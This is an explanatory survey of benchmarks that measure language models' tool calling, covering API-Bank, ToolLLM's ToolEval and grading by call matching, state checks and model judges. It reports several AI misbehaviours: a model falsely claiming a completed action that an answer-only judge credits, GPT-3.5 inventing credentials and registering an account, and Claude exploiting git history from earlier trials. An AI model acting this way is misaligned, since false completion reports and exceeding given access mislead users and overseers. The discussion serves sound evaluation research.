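# Benchmarks for tool use by language models: API-Bank, ToolLLM, StableToolBench and the shift to executable evaluation

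## How a model calls a tool and how the call can be graded

A language model by itself only produces text. In tool use, or function calling, the model writes a request to run an external function, other software runs the function, and the result goes back to the model as input. The function might look up the weather, query a company's database, send an email or issue a refund. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, distinguish tool use from work through a graphical interface, because the model exchanges structured calls and outputs with the tool instead of clicking on a screen. Developers often say "API" (application programming interface) where others say "tool", and both words mean a function that the model can call by name, with arguments.

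A tool-use benchmark consists of user requests, tools to serve them and a grading rule, and researchers use it to compare models. Two early benchmarks, both from 2023, are API-Bank, which had working tools and checked one call at a time, and ToolLLM, which had about sixteen thousand live APIs and used a model as the judge. Benchmark builders have wanted tools that behave like real services and tests that give the same result when rerun. These goals conflict because real web services change and sometimes disappear, and most designs since 2023 try to resolve this conflict in different ways.

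### One call from start to finish

Suppose a user types, "Move my dentist appointment on Thursday from 10:00 to 11:30." The calendar holds one record per appointment, with an ID, a title, a start time and a duration. The dentist appointment is record 118, which starts at 10:00 on 12 March 2026 and lasts 30 minutes.

The developer has already written a description of each tool, and the model receives this description but not the tool's code. In OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, a description consists mainly of a name, an explanation of when and how to use the function, and a list of parameters in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the fields that data must contain and their types. Tool descriptions in the Model Context Protocol (2024), an open standard through which models discover and call tools on servers, have the same three parts. For the calendar, the developer offers `search_events`,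 which takes a date; `update_event`, which takes an ID and a new start time; `shift_event`, which takes an ID and a number of minutes; and `create_event` and `delete_event`.

The model's first output is a structured call, `search_events(date="2026-03-12")`. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model only writes the call; the developer's application (or, for some tools, the model provider's servers) runs it and returns the result. Here the result contains the event's ID, 118, which the model could not have known before. The model then writes `update_event(event_id="118", start_time="2026-03-12 11:30")`. The application runs this call too, which changes the calendar, and the tool returns the updated record. Finally, the model tells the user that the appointment is now at 11:30. The full record of calls, responses and final answer is called the trajectory.

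Calls can also fail partway through a task, and a model can often recover. Under the Model Context Protocol, a call to an unknown tool produces a protocol error, while a tool that fails as it runs reports the failure in its result. *WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of office tasks, describes a model that tries to add a task to the "Front End" board, learns from the response that the board is named "Front end", and succeeds on the next call. The failed call does the user no harm, but a grader that counts calls may still penalize the model for it.

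Several earlier benchmarks ran their models through ReAct, a prompting method that Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022). The model writes a line of reasoning, takes an action, reads the result, and then reasons again. The reasoning doesn't change anything in the outside world. Researchers disagree about why the method helps. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced its success to close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the task.

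In the original WorkBench, software had to extract the ReAct action from free text, so a model could fail a task on formatting alone. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) reran the benchmark with the structured calls that model providers now support, and those failures disappeared. The older test had therefore partly measured a model's ability to keep to a text format.

### What answers the call

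Tool-use benchmarks differ in what responds when the model makes a call and in what the grader examines afterwards. People sort them into "static" and "executable" ones, which blurs these two differences. *MCPAgentBench* (2025) runs its tools in a sandbox, an environment cut off from real accounts and data, but by default it grades by comparing the tool names and parameters with a stored solution, a method people associate with static tests. The term "executable evaluation" is useful only for evaluation in which the calls run and their results or effects count towards the grade. The later move to executable evaluation cannot simply mean that tools began to run, because API-Bank and ToolLLM had already run theirs.

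In the simplest setup, the model writes a call and the grader inspects it, with no tool to return a result. This scales well because nobody has to build or host the functions. But the dentist request needs two calls, and the second contains an ID that only the first can return. If no tool responds, the benchmark must either put that ID in the prompt or use only requests in which no call depends on an earlier result.

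Live services are at the other end. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) treats them as the gold standard for fidelity, but notes that easily accessible APIs are often simple and read-only, while complex services are very hard to deploy, authenticate with and keep stable. For example, a public weather API is easier to include in a benchmark than a person's real calendar, which thousands of test runs could rewrite.

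Styles and colleagues ruled out real services such as Gmail because these need authentication and change over time. Instead, they built five small databases and wrote 26 tools to read and alter them. Ordinary code handles every call, so identical calls on identical data produce identical responses. This approach takes more labour and sacrifices some realism. Styles and Miller concede that a real inbox holds thousands of old messages and spam, and a real calendar holds years of events, so success rates in their sandbox are optimistic estimates of success at work.

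Another way to keep responses fixed is to record them. The builder calls the real service once, stores the response, and serves it from then on. In *ComplexFuncBench* (2025), a model receives the recorded response if its call is equivalent to the reference call, and a fixed error message otherwise. The recorded responses are authentic, but they cover only anticipated calls, so a sensible call outside that set gets an error that the real service would not have returned.

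The last option is simulation, where a second language model reads the tool's description and the call and writes a plausible response. It can answer calls that nobody recorded. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* calls the method scalable but unreliable, because simulators invent facts and fail to keep state consistent. In the calendar example, a simulator might confirm that the dentist appointment has moved to 11:30, then list it at 10:00 when the model searches again. Builders also combine methods. *ParaAgent* (2026), a system for training models to use tools, validates each call with fixed rules and keeps a cache of real responses alongside its simulator.

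### Four ways to grade one appointment

A grader can look at the call itself (call matching), what the call returned (result comparison), the data after the attempt (a final-state check), or what the model told the user. For the last of these, the grader is usually a model judge, another language model that decides whether the attempt succeeded. The table shows how these methods grade four attempts at the dentist request. The reference solution is a search followed by `update_event`. Every attempt begins with the correct search and ends by telling the user that the appointment is now at 11:30.

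| What the model does after the search | Call matching | Result comparison | Final-state check | Judge that reads only the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls `update_event` with 11:30 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Calls `shift_event` with 90 minutes | Fail | Pass, if both tools return the altered record | Pass | Pass |
| Creates a new appointment at 11:30 and deletes record 118 | Fail | Fail | Depends on whether the check compares IDs | Pass |
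| Nothing | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Call matching compares the model's calls with the reference. Comparing raw text could reject correct calls, since arguments such as `event_id` and `start_time` can come in either order without changing the meaning. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao et al., 2025) therefore compares abstract syntax trees, the parsed structure of a call, which separates the function's name from its arguments. A call to `shift_event` that moves the event ninety minutes, from 10:00 to 11:30, still fails because its function name differs from the reference, even though the user gets exactly what they wanted.

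How much this costs the model depends on the scoring. *AuditKIT* (2026), an evaluation toolkit, pairs the model's calls with reference calls and computes two fractions:

precision = matched calls / calls the model made

recall = matched calls / calls in the reference

With exact matching, the `shift_event` route matches one call out of two, so its precision and recall are both one half even though the result is perfect. A model that sends a malformed update and corrects it after reading the error has a recall of 1 and a precision of two thirds. Under an all-or-nothing rule, such as the strict metric in *UniToolCall* (2026), a single flawed call makes the score for the whole instance zero.

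Builders can loosen the match, but each way of doing so introduces another problem. A check on names alone accepts `update_event` even with a wrong start time, such as 15:00. *UniToolCall* standardises the calls and checks for an exact match. If there is none, it accepts a prediction whose text similarity to the reference is at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. This allows harmless differences in wording, but if the comparison covers the whole call, 12:30 in place of 11:30 could easily pass too, because nearly all the other characters match. It is safer to list several acceptable routes, as *AuditKIT* allows, but somebody has to think of them all beforehand. The toolkit also scores the model against whichever route fits best, so its documentation describes the score as optimistic and not as independent evidence of success.

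Result comparison checks whether a call returns the same response as the reference call, even if the calls themselves differ. *ComplexFuncBench* includes this among its tests of equivalence. It works well for lookups, where the user wants the response itself. For actions, it depends on how much the tool returns. If `update_event` and `shift_event` both return the altered record, a correct call to either one passes. But if every calendar tool returns only "OK", a call that moves the wrong appointment also passes.

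The final-state check inspects the calendar after the model stops, regardless of which calls the model made. Styles and colleagues call this outcome-centric evaluation. Their grader compares the sandbox databases with the state a correct solution would have left. A model can therefore pass with either `update_event` or `shift_event`. A model that moves the dentist appointment but also deletes Friday's lunch fails, whereas call matching that checks only the update would miss the deletion. Of the four methods, this one comes closest to measuring what the user cares about, at least for requests that change something.

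State checks have their own faults. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had experts read full trajectories from four benchmarks and compared their verdicts with the official ones. The errors included state checks that failed a model over punctuation or fields irrelevant to the request. The attempt that deletes record 118 and creates a new appointment has this problem, because the new record has a new ID. The ID might matter, for example if a reminder on the user's phone points to the old one, so the benchmark's builder should decide deliberately whether to check it. One way is to replace the comparison of whole databases with a short list of conditions that must all hold: one dentist appointment on Thursday, at 11:30, for 30 minutes, and every other record unchanged. Vaghasiya and colleagues built their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, on conditions like these.

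Tasks that require no action are harder to grade. If the user had said "move it to 11:30 if I'm free" and 11:30 was taken, the correct final state would be the original one, so a model that did nothing would pass. In the original WorkBench, 18 percent of tasks require no action. Answering a question such as "When is my dentist appointment?" also leaves the data unchanged, so a state check cannot grade the answer. The expected state can also be wrong. One WorkBench task required the model to move a meeting two hours later, to end at 18:30, although the prompt said that no meeting may end after 18:00. Styles and Miller found that a model that correctly refused had been marked wrong.

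A model judge can handle open questions, unexpected routes and polite refusals, but it is also the grader that a confident false claim can fool. In the table's last row, the model finds the appointment and says it has moved it, but never makes the change. A judge that sees only the request and the answer has no evidence against the claim. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives a similar example: an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Giving the judge the whole trajectory helps a good deal, because the judge can then see that the call is missing. However, Vaghasiya and colleagues list "hallucinated completion", where a judge credits work that the model did not do, among the failures of judge-based benchmarks.

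Tool-Veritas checks the facts with code first and uses a judge only for matters such as the quality of the message to the user. The judge cannot overturn a failed data check. This approach seems right wherever the data is enough to determine the grade, and Anthropic likewise recommends deterministic graders where possible and model graders where necessary. It does not help with a live service whose database the grader cannot access.

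### Why the same test has to behave the same way twice

Researchers rarely test all the models they want to compare on the same day, and scores from different days are comparable only if the tools behaved the same way each time. Suppose one team tests a model on the dentist task in March, and another team tests a newer model in September, which fails. If the calendar service renamed `start_time` to `start` in between and the benchmark's tool description still has the old name, the failure isn't evidence about the newer model's ability. The same is true if the service has begun to require a key or has shut down.

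The tools' data matter as much as their code. If the dentist appointment is still at 11:30 from the March run, the task is already done when the September model starts. Anthropic therefore advises starting every trial from a clean environment. It reports that in some internal tests Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history (the log of code changes) from previous trials.

Graders can also drift, because a judge is a language model that its provider may update or withdraw. Even an unchanged judge can give different verdicts on the same borderline trajectory. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe a more avoidable case in LiveMCPBench, a benchmark of tasks on MCP servers. On every run, its default scoring program has a model write new criteria for each task and then has a model grade the attempt against them. Two identical attempts to move an appointment could therefore be graded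 against different criteria, only one set of which requires a confirmation message.

Correcting a benchmark also makes new scores incomparable with old ones. After Styles and Miller corrected WorkBench's answer keys and prompts, they graded the same GPT-4 model on both versions, and it scored higher on the new one. They therefore trust comparisons only between models that ran on the 2026 version.

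Even when the tools and grader stay the same, a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so a careful comparison needs several attempts per task. Repetition averages out this random variation, but it doesn't correct for a renamed parameter, which will make the September model fail every time.

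## API-Bank: working tools, checked one call at a time

API-Bank is a collection of dialogues in which an assistant has to call tools for a user, together with working code for every tool. The first version of *API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, April 2023) had 53 APIs and 264 dialogues. The December 2023 version (Li and colleagues) has 73 APIs and 314 dialogues, which contain 753 calls.

### The tools and the three levels

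Li and colleagues began by interviewing more than 500 people who wanted extra tools in a language model. Some needed only two or three APIs, while others needed hundreds. Some were happy to split a complex request into steps, while others wanted to state it once and leave the rest to the model. That gives four combinations, but planning several calls turned out to be easy when the model can see every API, so the team merged two of them, leaving three levels.

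At the first level, Call, the prompt contains the API descriptions and the model has to write the correct call. At the second, Retrieve+Call, the model starts with only a search tool, API Search, and has to find an API before calling it. At the third, Plan+Retrieve+Call, a single request needs a chain of APIs, and the model has to find them all.

To use API Search, the model reduces the user's need to a few keywords. Software converts the keywords and each API's description into embeddings, lists of numbers in which texts with similar meanings get similar values. It then computes the cosine similarity between the keywords' embedding q and each API's embedding d:

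cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The model receives only the description of the API that most closely matches its search keywords. For a request to calculate (5+3)*6, it might search for "calculator", read the description of `Calculator`, send it the formula and get back 48. If the closest match is the wrong API, the model has to search again with different keywords.

Senior engineers spent 98 person-days writing the 73 APIs. Nineteen manage schedules, 22 look up or process information, and the rest handle areas such as accounts, health records, smart homes and money. To keep responses the same from run to run, the engineers gave each database initial entries, which the system restores before each evaluation. For APIs that depend on the outside world, such as a search engine, they recorded the results of the queries in the test dialogues and hard-coded them. API-Bank therefore already combined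 a sandbox with recorded responses in 2023, though the recordings cover only the annotators' own queries.

Computer science students wrote the dialogues. Two of them discussed how to annotate each one, and two more checked its format, its logic and whether the calls made sense. Each dialogue cost about $8. The team discarded 21.5 percent of the 400 dialogues and kept 314, with 214 at the first level and 50 at each of the other two.

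### What counts as a correct call

The main score is accuracy, the number of correct calls divided by the number of predictions. Li and colleagues run the model's call and count it as correct if it makes the same database queries or changes as the annotated call and returns the same result. For example, if the annotated call sends the calculator (5+3)*6, a call that sends 6*(5+3) is also correct, because both return 48.

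The evaluation code is stricter than the definition. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.benchmarks.apibank*, which adapts the original evaluator for an open-source agent library, first compares the name of the API with the annotated name and fails the call if they differ. If they match, it runs the call and compares the results using a rule specific to that API. In *RubricRefine*, LeVine, Evers and colleagues (2026) describe the same order in the evaluator they used. If an annotator had moved the dentist appointment with `update_event`, a call to `shift_event` would therefore fail here too, even though the calendar would end up the same.

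More importantly, the code shows that the model continues the annotated dialogue rather than its own. For each annotated call, CAMEL-AI's version cuts the dialogue off just before that call, gives the model everything up to that point, and asks for the next API request. A dialogue with three calls becomes three separate questions. If the model gets the first one wrong, the second still contains the correct first call and its result. The adaptation covers only the first two levels. At the first level, it shows the model only the APIs that the annotated dialogue uses, so the model never has to ignore an irrelevant tool. Li and colleagues compare this level to slot filling.

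This design keeps an early mistake from affecting the grades for later calls. But accuracy per call is a poor guide to whether the model would finish a task. If a model gets each call right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets n calls in a row right with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.64 and three calls, that is about 0.26. Real errors are not independent, and a model working from its own results can repair some of them, so the true rate could be well above or below this.

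The design also doesn't test whether a model can decide when to call a tool, because the prompt tells it that a call is due. In the first version, GPT-3.5 made 181 errors at the first level, and 127 of them were replies with no call. Sometimes it asked the user to confirm or announced that it was about to make a call. Li and colleagues concede that some of these replies would be reasonable in an ordinary conversation, but they marked them wrong because the instructions clearly asked for a call.

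In the third level of the first version, human testers instead talked to the model in eight scenarios, and the model continued from the results of its own calls. In one scenario, GPT-3.5 was supposed to add an entry to the user's agenda. It didn't have the user's login details, so it made up a username and password, and the login failed. It then searched for another tool, found the one that registers new accounts, registered the made-up user and added the entry to that account's agenda. A test that restores the annotated history after every call would have recorded the wrong login but not the calls it led to.

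In these scenarios, GPT-4 needed about 35 percent more turns than people did. Li and colleagues advised treating the figures as a rough guide only, because the testers added uncertainty. The December version replaced the scenarios with the 50 annotated dialogues.

### Scores in 2023

| Model | Call | Retrieve+Call | Plan+Retrieve+Call | Reply overlap (ROUGE-L), Call level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Davinci | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.10 |
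| ChatGLM-6B | 23.6% | 13.3% | 0.0% | 0.25 |
| Alpaca-7B | 24.1% | 5.2% | 0.0% | 0.02 |
| Lynx-7B | 49.9% | 30.4% | 20.0% | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.4% | 38.5% | 22.0% | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 63.7% | 37.0% | 70.0% | 0.37 |

These scores are dated, but they show which differences between models the benchmark could detect. GPT-3 Davinci, with 175 billion parameters, got almost no calls right, while models with six or seven billion got almost a quarter right. Li and colleagues suspect the reason is instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions and which GPT-3 had not had. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differed little on the first two levels. At the second level, their percentages are consistent with 50 correct calls for GPT-4 and 52 for GPT-3.5, out of 135.

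GPT-3.5 scored between 80 and 90 percent on two other benchmarks, APIBench and ToolAlpaca. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to API-Bank's hand-written test set, since language models generated the requests in the other two. Strict grading could also explain some of the gap.

The last column of the table gives the ROUGE-L score of the reply that the model writes after a call. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the model's reply and the annotator's reply share in the same order, then combines the fractions of the two replies that this sequence covers. If the annotator wrote "The meeting has been deleted", a model that replies "The meeting has not been deleted" scores about 0.91, and one that replies "I removed it" scores 0. The score is therefore close to useless for checking whether the user got a true answer. Because it rewards the annotator's phrasing, it is unsurprising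 that GPT-4 got a lower reply score than Lynx at this level despite making more correct calls.

### Why GPT-4 did better at the hardest level

GPT-3.5 and Lynx got worse from one level to the next. GPT-4 fell from 63.7 to 37.0 percent and then rose to 70.0. The third level is small, so luck is worth ruling out. Every score there is an even percentage, which fits one grade for each of the 50 dialogues, and the standard error of GPT-4's score is then

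√(0.70 × 0.30 / 50) ≈ 0.065

This gives a 95 percent margin of about 13 points, so the score could plausibly have been anywhere from 57 to 83 percent. With 135 calls, the margin at the second level is about 8 points, though it should be wider because calls from the same dialogue tend to succeed or fail together. Even if each level had only 50 independent observations, the 33-point gap would have a margin of about 18 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

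Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 is good at reasoning and planning. That may explain why it beat GPT-3.5 by 48 points at the third level, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4 did so badly at the second, where there is less to plan.

Failed retrieval makes up 68 percent of the errors in API-Bank's error table for GPT-4. Another 18 percent are calls that the evaluator could not parse, because GPT-4 sometimes wrote several calls at once against the instructions. The rest are invalid or missing parameters. The table probably covers only some of GPT-4's errors, since its percentages fit a total of 28 (or a multiple of 28), while the scores imply about 245. Retrieval alone cannot explain the difference between the second and third levels, because both depend equally on API Search.

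A better explanation may be that the two levels grade different things. At the second level, each search is a graded call that the model can attempt only once. In the first version, searches accounted for 34 of GPT-3.5's 80 errors at this level. If the third level has one grade per dialogue and the model works from its own results, a poor search does not lower the grade as long as a later one finds the right API. Li and colleagues saw GPT-3.5 refine its searches this way when it talked to human testers. It is unclear from the published description of the metric whether the final version of the third level allowed this. Even if it did, GPT-3.5's score of 22 percent there suggests that retrying was not enough without the ability to plan. Splitting GPT-4's second-level errors into searches and other calls would help test this explanation. For now, GPT-4's scores of 70 percent at the third level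 and 37 percent at the second are not evidence that it found planning easier than retrieval.

### Lynx and its simulated training data

At $8 a dialogue, people could not write enough examples to train a model. Li and colleagues tried giving ChatGPT all their requirements in one prompt, but only 5 percent of the output was usable, and GPT-4 managed 25 percent. They then divided the work among five "agents", each of them ChatGPT with a different prompt:

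1. The first agent proposes subject areas, such as fitness.
2. The second invents APIs for an area, with real public APIs as examples.
3. The third picks some of these APIs and one of the three levels, and writes a matching user request.
4. The fourth writes the calls, the responses the APIs might give, and the assistant's reply.
5. The fifth checks the result, and it discarded 35 percent.

Annotators judged 94 of 100 sampled dialogues usable, at a cost of $0.10 each. The finished set has 1,888 dialogues and 2,138 APIs. API-Bank's entry in the paper's comparison of benchmarks uses that second number, but the APIs behind it exist only as descriptions with made-up responses, and the test still rests on the 73 that run. (ToolBench, which appeared a few months after API-Bank's first version, lists 16,464.)

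Li and colleagues used this data to train Lynx, starting from Alpaca-7B. Accuracy rose from 24.1 to 49.9 percent at the first level and from 0 to 20 percent at the third. Alpaca's most common error was replying without calling an API, which made up 37 percent of its errors but 5 percent of Lynx's. Lynx's most common error, at 61 percent, was "API hallucination", which the paper defines as any API name that differs from the annotated one. This also covers real but wrong APIs. Some of the names were invented, including those of APIs that Lynx had seen in training but that the test prompt did not offer.

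The evidence that this data is better than other synthetic data is weak. Alpaca trained on ToolAlpaca's examples reached 53.9 percent at the first level, against 54.6 for Lynx, a difference of about three calls in 399. Lynx was trained on fewer examples, 6,184 instead of 10,366. But the main results list Lynx at 49.9 percent on the same level, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

### API-Bank in 2025 and 2026

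Researchers still use API-Bank, often to measure small models before and after training. *ToolRL* (2025), *Capability-Aligned Hierarchical Learning for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) and *MATCH* (2026) report results on both API-Bank and the Berkeley leaderboard. *SPT* (Sun, Li and Cheng, 2026) uses API-Bank with three other tool-use benchmarks, and reports API-Bank scores from 8 to 53 percent for models with 1.6 to 7 billion parameters.

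Some teams changed the scoring. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) uses only the first two abilities and requires names and parameters to match the annotation exactly. *HarnessForge* (2026) has 114 test instances, and its scoring includes how far the API names overlap in the right order. Papers also disagree about what the levels are. *Capability-Aligned Hierarchical Learning for Tool-Augmented LLMs* describes the second as multi-step interaction with simple dependencies, but in the original, each query at that level needs a single API once the model has found it. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) treats the whole benchmark as a test of individual calls. The 72.2 percent overall that *MATCH* reports therefore can't be read as a 12-point improvement on the 60.2 percent that GPT-4 got in 2023.

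Wang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *SMOPD*, measured how much the scoring rule affects results. Their version of API-Bank has 597 items, with 399 at the first level, 67 at the second and 131 at the third. They first compared each call's name and parameters with the reference. They call this the original scorer, although Li and colleagues defined correctness by the effect of running the call. They then sent the failures to a model judge, which could accept a call if it did the same job. On the same outputs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 65.7 percent by exact matching and 87.1 percent with the judge.

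Some answers that exact matching rejects and the judge accepts plainly deserve credit, such as "Fatigue" where the reference has "fatigue". Wang and colleagues also count "Chronic fatigue syndrome" as a correct and more specific version of "fatigue", which is more doubtful. It is a diagnosis, while the API takes a symptom, and a symptom search could well return something else. Their 3-billion-parameter model still scores below the smaller one with the judge, at 77.4 percent against 87.1, although they attribute its lower score entirely to exact matching penalizing its richer answers.

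LeVine and colleagues used API-Bank as a control because it lacks multi-step tasks. In their method, a model writes a checklist for a task and repairs its code against the list before running it, which is meant to catch errors in how one call feeds into the next. The method raised average success from 62 to 86 percent on M3ToolEval, which has such dependencies. On API-Bank, where they expected no benefit, scores dropped by about three points. The checklist often named the wrong API for the current step, such as one that changes an appointment when the user now wanted to cancel it.

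Their results also suggest that models may be near API-Bank's ceiling under strict scoring, and that this ceiling may be well below 100 percent. Without the checklist, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o and o3-mini all scored 72 percent, and no combination of model and method scored above 74. Four models of different strength would be unlikely to get the same score unless something in the test limited them, perhaps annotated calls that a competent model has no way to guess. However, each run had only about 50 predictions, so one call changes the score by about two points, and none of the four was a leading model by 2026. Someone would have to read the failed calls to find out whether the test is the limit. With a lenient judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model already scores 87 percent, which leaves little room to tell strong models apart.

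## ToolLLM: sixteen thousand live APIs and a model as judge

For *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) collected 16,464 APIs that other developers were already running on the internet, and let models call them live. API-Bank, by contrast, used 73 tools that its engineers wrote by hand, with any data from outside sources fixed in advance. A GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT wrote ToolLLM's requests, found example solutions and judged the results, so the project needed little human labour. The team named the dataset ToolBench, the grader ToolEval, and the model they trained on the data ToolLLaMA.

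### Building ToolBench

The APIs come from RapidAPI, an online marketplace where developers offer APIs that anyone with a registered key can call. A "tool" on RapidAPI is a bundle of APIs; a film tool, for example, might have one that lists genres and another that searches by title. The site sorts its APIs into 49 broad categories, such as sports and finance, and more than 500 narrower collections.

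Qin and colleagues gathered the documentation of 53,190 APIs in 10,853 tools. They then called the APIs and removed those that did not work, took too long to respond, or returned error messages or the source code of a web page. That left 16,464 APIs in 3,451 tools, or 31 percent of the original APIs. The filter showed only that an API worked when it was checked, and its developer could still change it or shut it down later.

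Models see real API responses, sometimes shortened because many were too long for the models of 2023. For each API, ChatGPT chose which fields to drop based on an example response. When a response exceeds 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), software removes those fields, then cuts anything still past the first 1,024 tokens. The team checked the results by hand and found that the important information survived. Still, a model that needs the last item of a very long list may never see it.

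API-Bank started by asking people what they wanted from a model with tools. ToolLLM instead started with the APIs, sampling a few at a time for ToolBench and having ChatGPT write requests that would need them. Each prompt contained the APIs' documentation and three example requests from a pool of 48 written by experts. ChatGPT had to write ten requests, each needing at least two APIs, and list the relevant APIs for each. It was not supposed to name the APIs in the requests, and it had to make up any specific details the APIs required, such as an IP address or a company name.

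The instructions fall into three groups:

- I1 has 87,413 instructions, each for several APIs of one tool.
- I2 has 84,815 instructions, each for two to five tools from the same category.
- I3 has 25,251 instructions, each for two to five tools from the same collection.

ToolLLM combines tools only from the same category or collection because tools picked at random rarely fit into one natural request. Even with this restriction, the fit can be loose. The multi-tool prompt gives ChatGPT an example request in which a user who wants to name a newborn cat after Kobe and hold a party for it asks for cat facts, basketball news and a hotel in Houston.

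ChatGPT then tried to carry out every instruction with live API calls. The team kept 126,486 pairs of an instruction and a successful solution path, about 64 for every 100 instructions, and trained ToolLLaMA on these pairs.

### Six test groups and a short list of tools

The test set has 1,100 separate instructions in six groups, which differ in how much would be new to a model trained on ToolBench.

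| Group | Tools per instruction | What is new | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1-Inst. | One | The instruction | 200 |
| I1-Tool | One | The tool, but not its category | 200 |
| I1-Cat. | One | The tool and its category | 200 |
| I2-Inst. | Several from one category | The instruction | 200 |
| I2-Cat. | Several from one category | The tools and their category | 200 |
| I3-Inst. | Several from one collection | The instruction | 100 |

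In the main experiment, a model receives only what Qin and colleagues call the oracle APIs, the ones ChatGPT was shown when it wrote the instruction. A multi-tool instruction comes with at most fifteen, since the team sampled no more than three from each tool. The model still has to choose among them, and some may be irrelevant, but it does not have to search all 16,464 APIs. That total therefore shows how varied the benchmark is, not how hard it is to choose a tool in any one task.

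### DFSDT: a search that can turn back

ReAct, which alternates reasoning with calls, follows a single path. In pilot studies, the team found that one wrong call could trap a model in a loop, for example repeating the same faulty request, and that even GPT-4 often failed to find a solution. They therefore developed DFSDT, short for "depth-first search-based decision tree". It works as follows:

1. The model reads the instruction and the API descriptions, writes a short thought and makes a call. The live API responds, and the conversation up to that point becomes a node in a tree.
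2. The model continues from the newest node, one call at a time, until it calls a special function named `Finish`. This function has two options, to give an answer or to give up and restart.
3. If the model gives an answer, the search ends.
4. If the model gives up, the software abandons that node and opens a new branch from an earlier one. It shows the model which actions it has already tried there, asks for a different one, and goes back to the second step.

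In the paper's illustration, a user wants a birthday surprise for a friend whose favourite actress is Hailee Steinfeld. If the API for details about her returns a server-unavailable error, the model can abandon that branch and try another API. If the model finds information about her recent films, it can suggest a Spider-Woman mask and finish.

A textbook depth-first search would generate several possible next calls at each node, rank them, and follow the best. Ranking n calls by comparing two at a time takes on the order of n log n requests to a language model. Qin and colleagues noticed that the call the model generated first usually ranked highest, so they skipped the ranking. The resulting procedure, a pre-order traversal, follows the first call as far as it leads and generates an alternative only after that branch has failed. If no branch fails, the model does the same thing it would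 have done under ReAct, so easy instructions require no extra requests.

Turning back restores the conversation but not the service's data. This does not matter for a weather lookup, but in the dentist example a model might create a second appointment and then give up. The appointment would stay in the calendar, but the conversation in the new branch would have no record of it. ToolEval would probably not detect this, because it judges the solution path and does not inspect a service's data afterwards.

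### What ToolEval counts as a pass

API-Bank could compare each call with an annotated one. Qin and colleagues considered this infeasible for ToolBench because the APIs on RapidAPI vary over time and an instruction can have unlimited valid solutions. The 2023 version of the paper also said that models being compared must use the same version of the APIs. This sentence is missing from the final version, by Qin, Liang and colleagues (2024). The requirement is sound, but researchers cannot enforce it when they test against other people's live services.

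ToolEval therefore gives the solution path to ChatGPT, which first decides whether the instruction is solvable. It counts as solvable if, for example, at least one of the available tools could help. It is unsolvable if every tool is irrelevant or the instruction contains invalid information, such as a bad email address. ChatGPT then applies these rules:

| Instruction | How the model finished | What happened | Verdict |
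|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable | Gave up | It tried all the APIs extensively and got nothing helpful | Pass |
| Solvable | Gave up | It tried only a few APIs, or got valid information | Fail |
| Solvable | Answered | The answer fully resolves the instruction | Pass |
| Solvable | Answered | It tried all the APIs and got nothing valid, and the answer is a refusal or does not resolve the instruction | Pass |
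| Solvable | Answered | The tools gave valid information, but the answer is a refusal or incomplete | Fail |
| Solvable | Answered | The judge cannot tell whether the answer resolves the instruction | Unsure |
| Unsolvable | Answered | The answer resolves the instruction after all | Pass |
| Unsolvable | Answered | The answer is a refusal | Pass |
| Unsolvable | Answered | The model made up a success | Fail |
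| Unsolvable | Gave up | Anything | Pass |

ChatGPT judges each path at least four times, and the majority verdict decides the result. The pass rate is the share of instructions that pass. Six of the ten outcomes in the table are passes, but the user gets what they asked for in only two of those six.

Suppose a user asks for tomorrow's weather in Lisbon, and the model has two weather APIs. On Monday both work, so the model calls one, reports the forecast and passes. On Tuesday both servers are down. The model calls each API, gets two error messages, gives up and passes again. A weaker model that failed on Monday by misreading the forecast could also pass on Tuesday, because it would receive no forecast to read.

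There is a good reason for this leniency. A model can't repair a dead server, and saying that the tools failed is much better than inventing a forecast. The problem is that the pass rate combines two different achievements, completing a task and recognising that it can't be completed. Let b be the share of tasks whose APIs all return nothing useful, s the model's success rate when the APIs work, and g the share of broken tasks on which the model tries everything and admits defeat. Then:

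pass rate = (1 − b)s + bg

If s is 0.5 and g is 0.9, the pass rate is 50 percent when every API works. If broken APIs affect a fifth of the tasks, the pass rate rises to 58 percent, even though the model completes only 40 percent of tasks instead of 50. Broken APIs raise the pass rate whenever g is greater than s.

Irrelevant tools can inflate the pass rate, just as broken ones can. In *AnyTool*, Du, Wei and Zhang (2024) gave models randomly chosen APIs for each ToolBench instruction. Their judge, GPT-4, labelled most of the instructions unsolvable, and the pass rate came to 99.0 percent. Their formula counts every unsolvable instruction as a pass, whereas ToolEval's written rules fail a model that makes up a success, so the original rules might have produced a somewhat lower but still inflated number. Du and colleagues then removed the unsolvable instructions by hand and counted only solved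 tasks as passes. *EcoAct* (2024), a later method for choosing tools, uses the same correction. *StableToolBench* (2024), a rebuilt version of the benchmark, also uses tasks judged solvable in advance.

ToolEval's second metric, the win rate, compares two solution paths for the same instruction. A path that passed beats one that failed. If both passed or both failed, ChatGPT chooses between them using six criteria:

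- how much of the necessary information the answer contains
- whether the answer accurately describes what the model did and what failed
- how well the answer explains any failure
- how many milestones the model reached
- how many potentially useful APIs it tried
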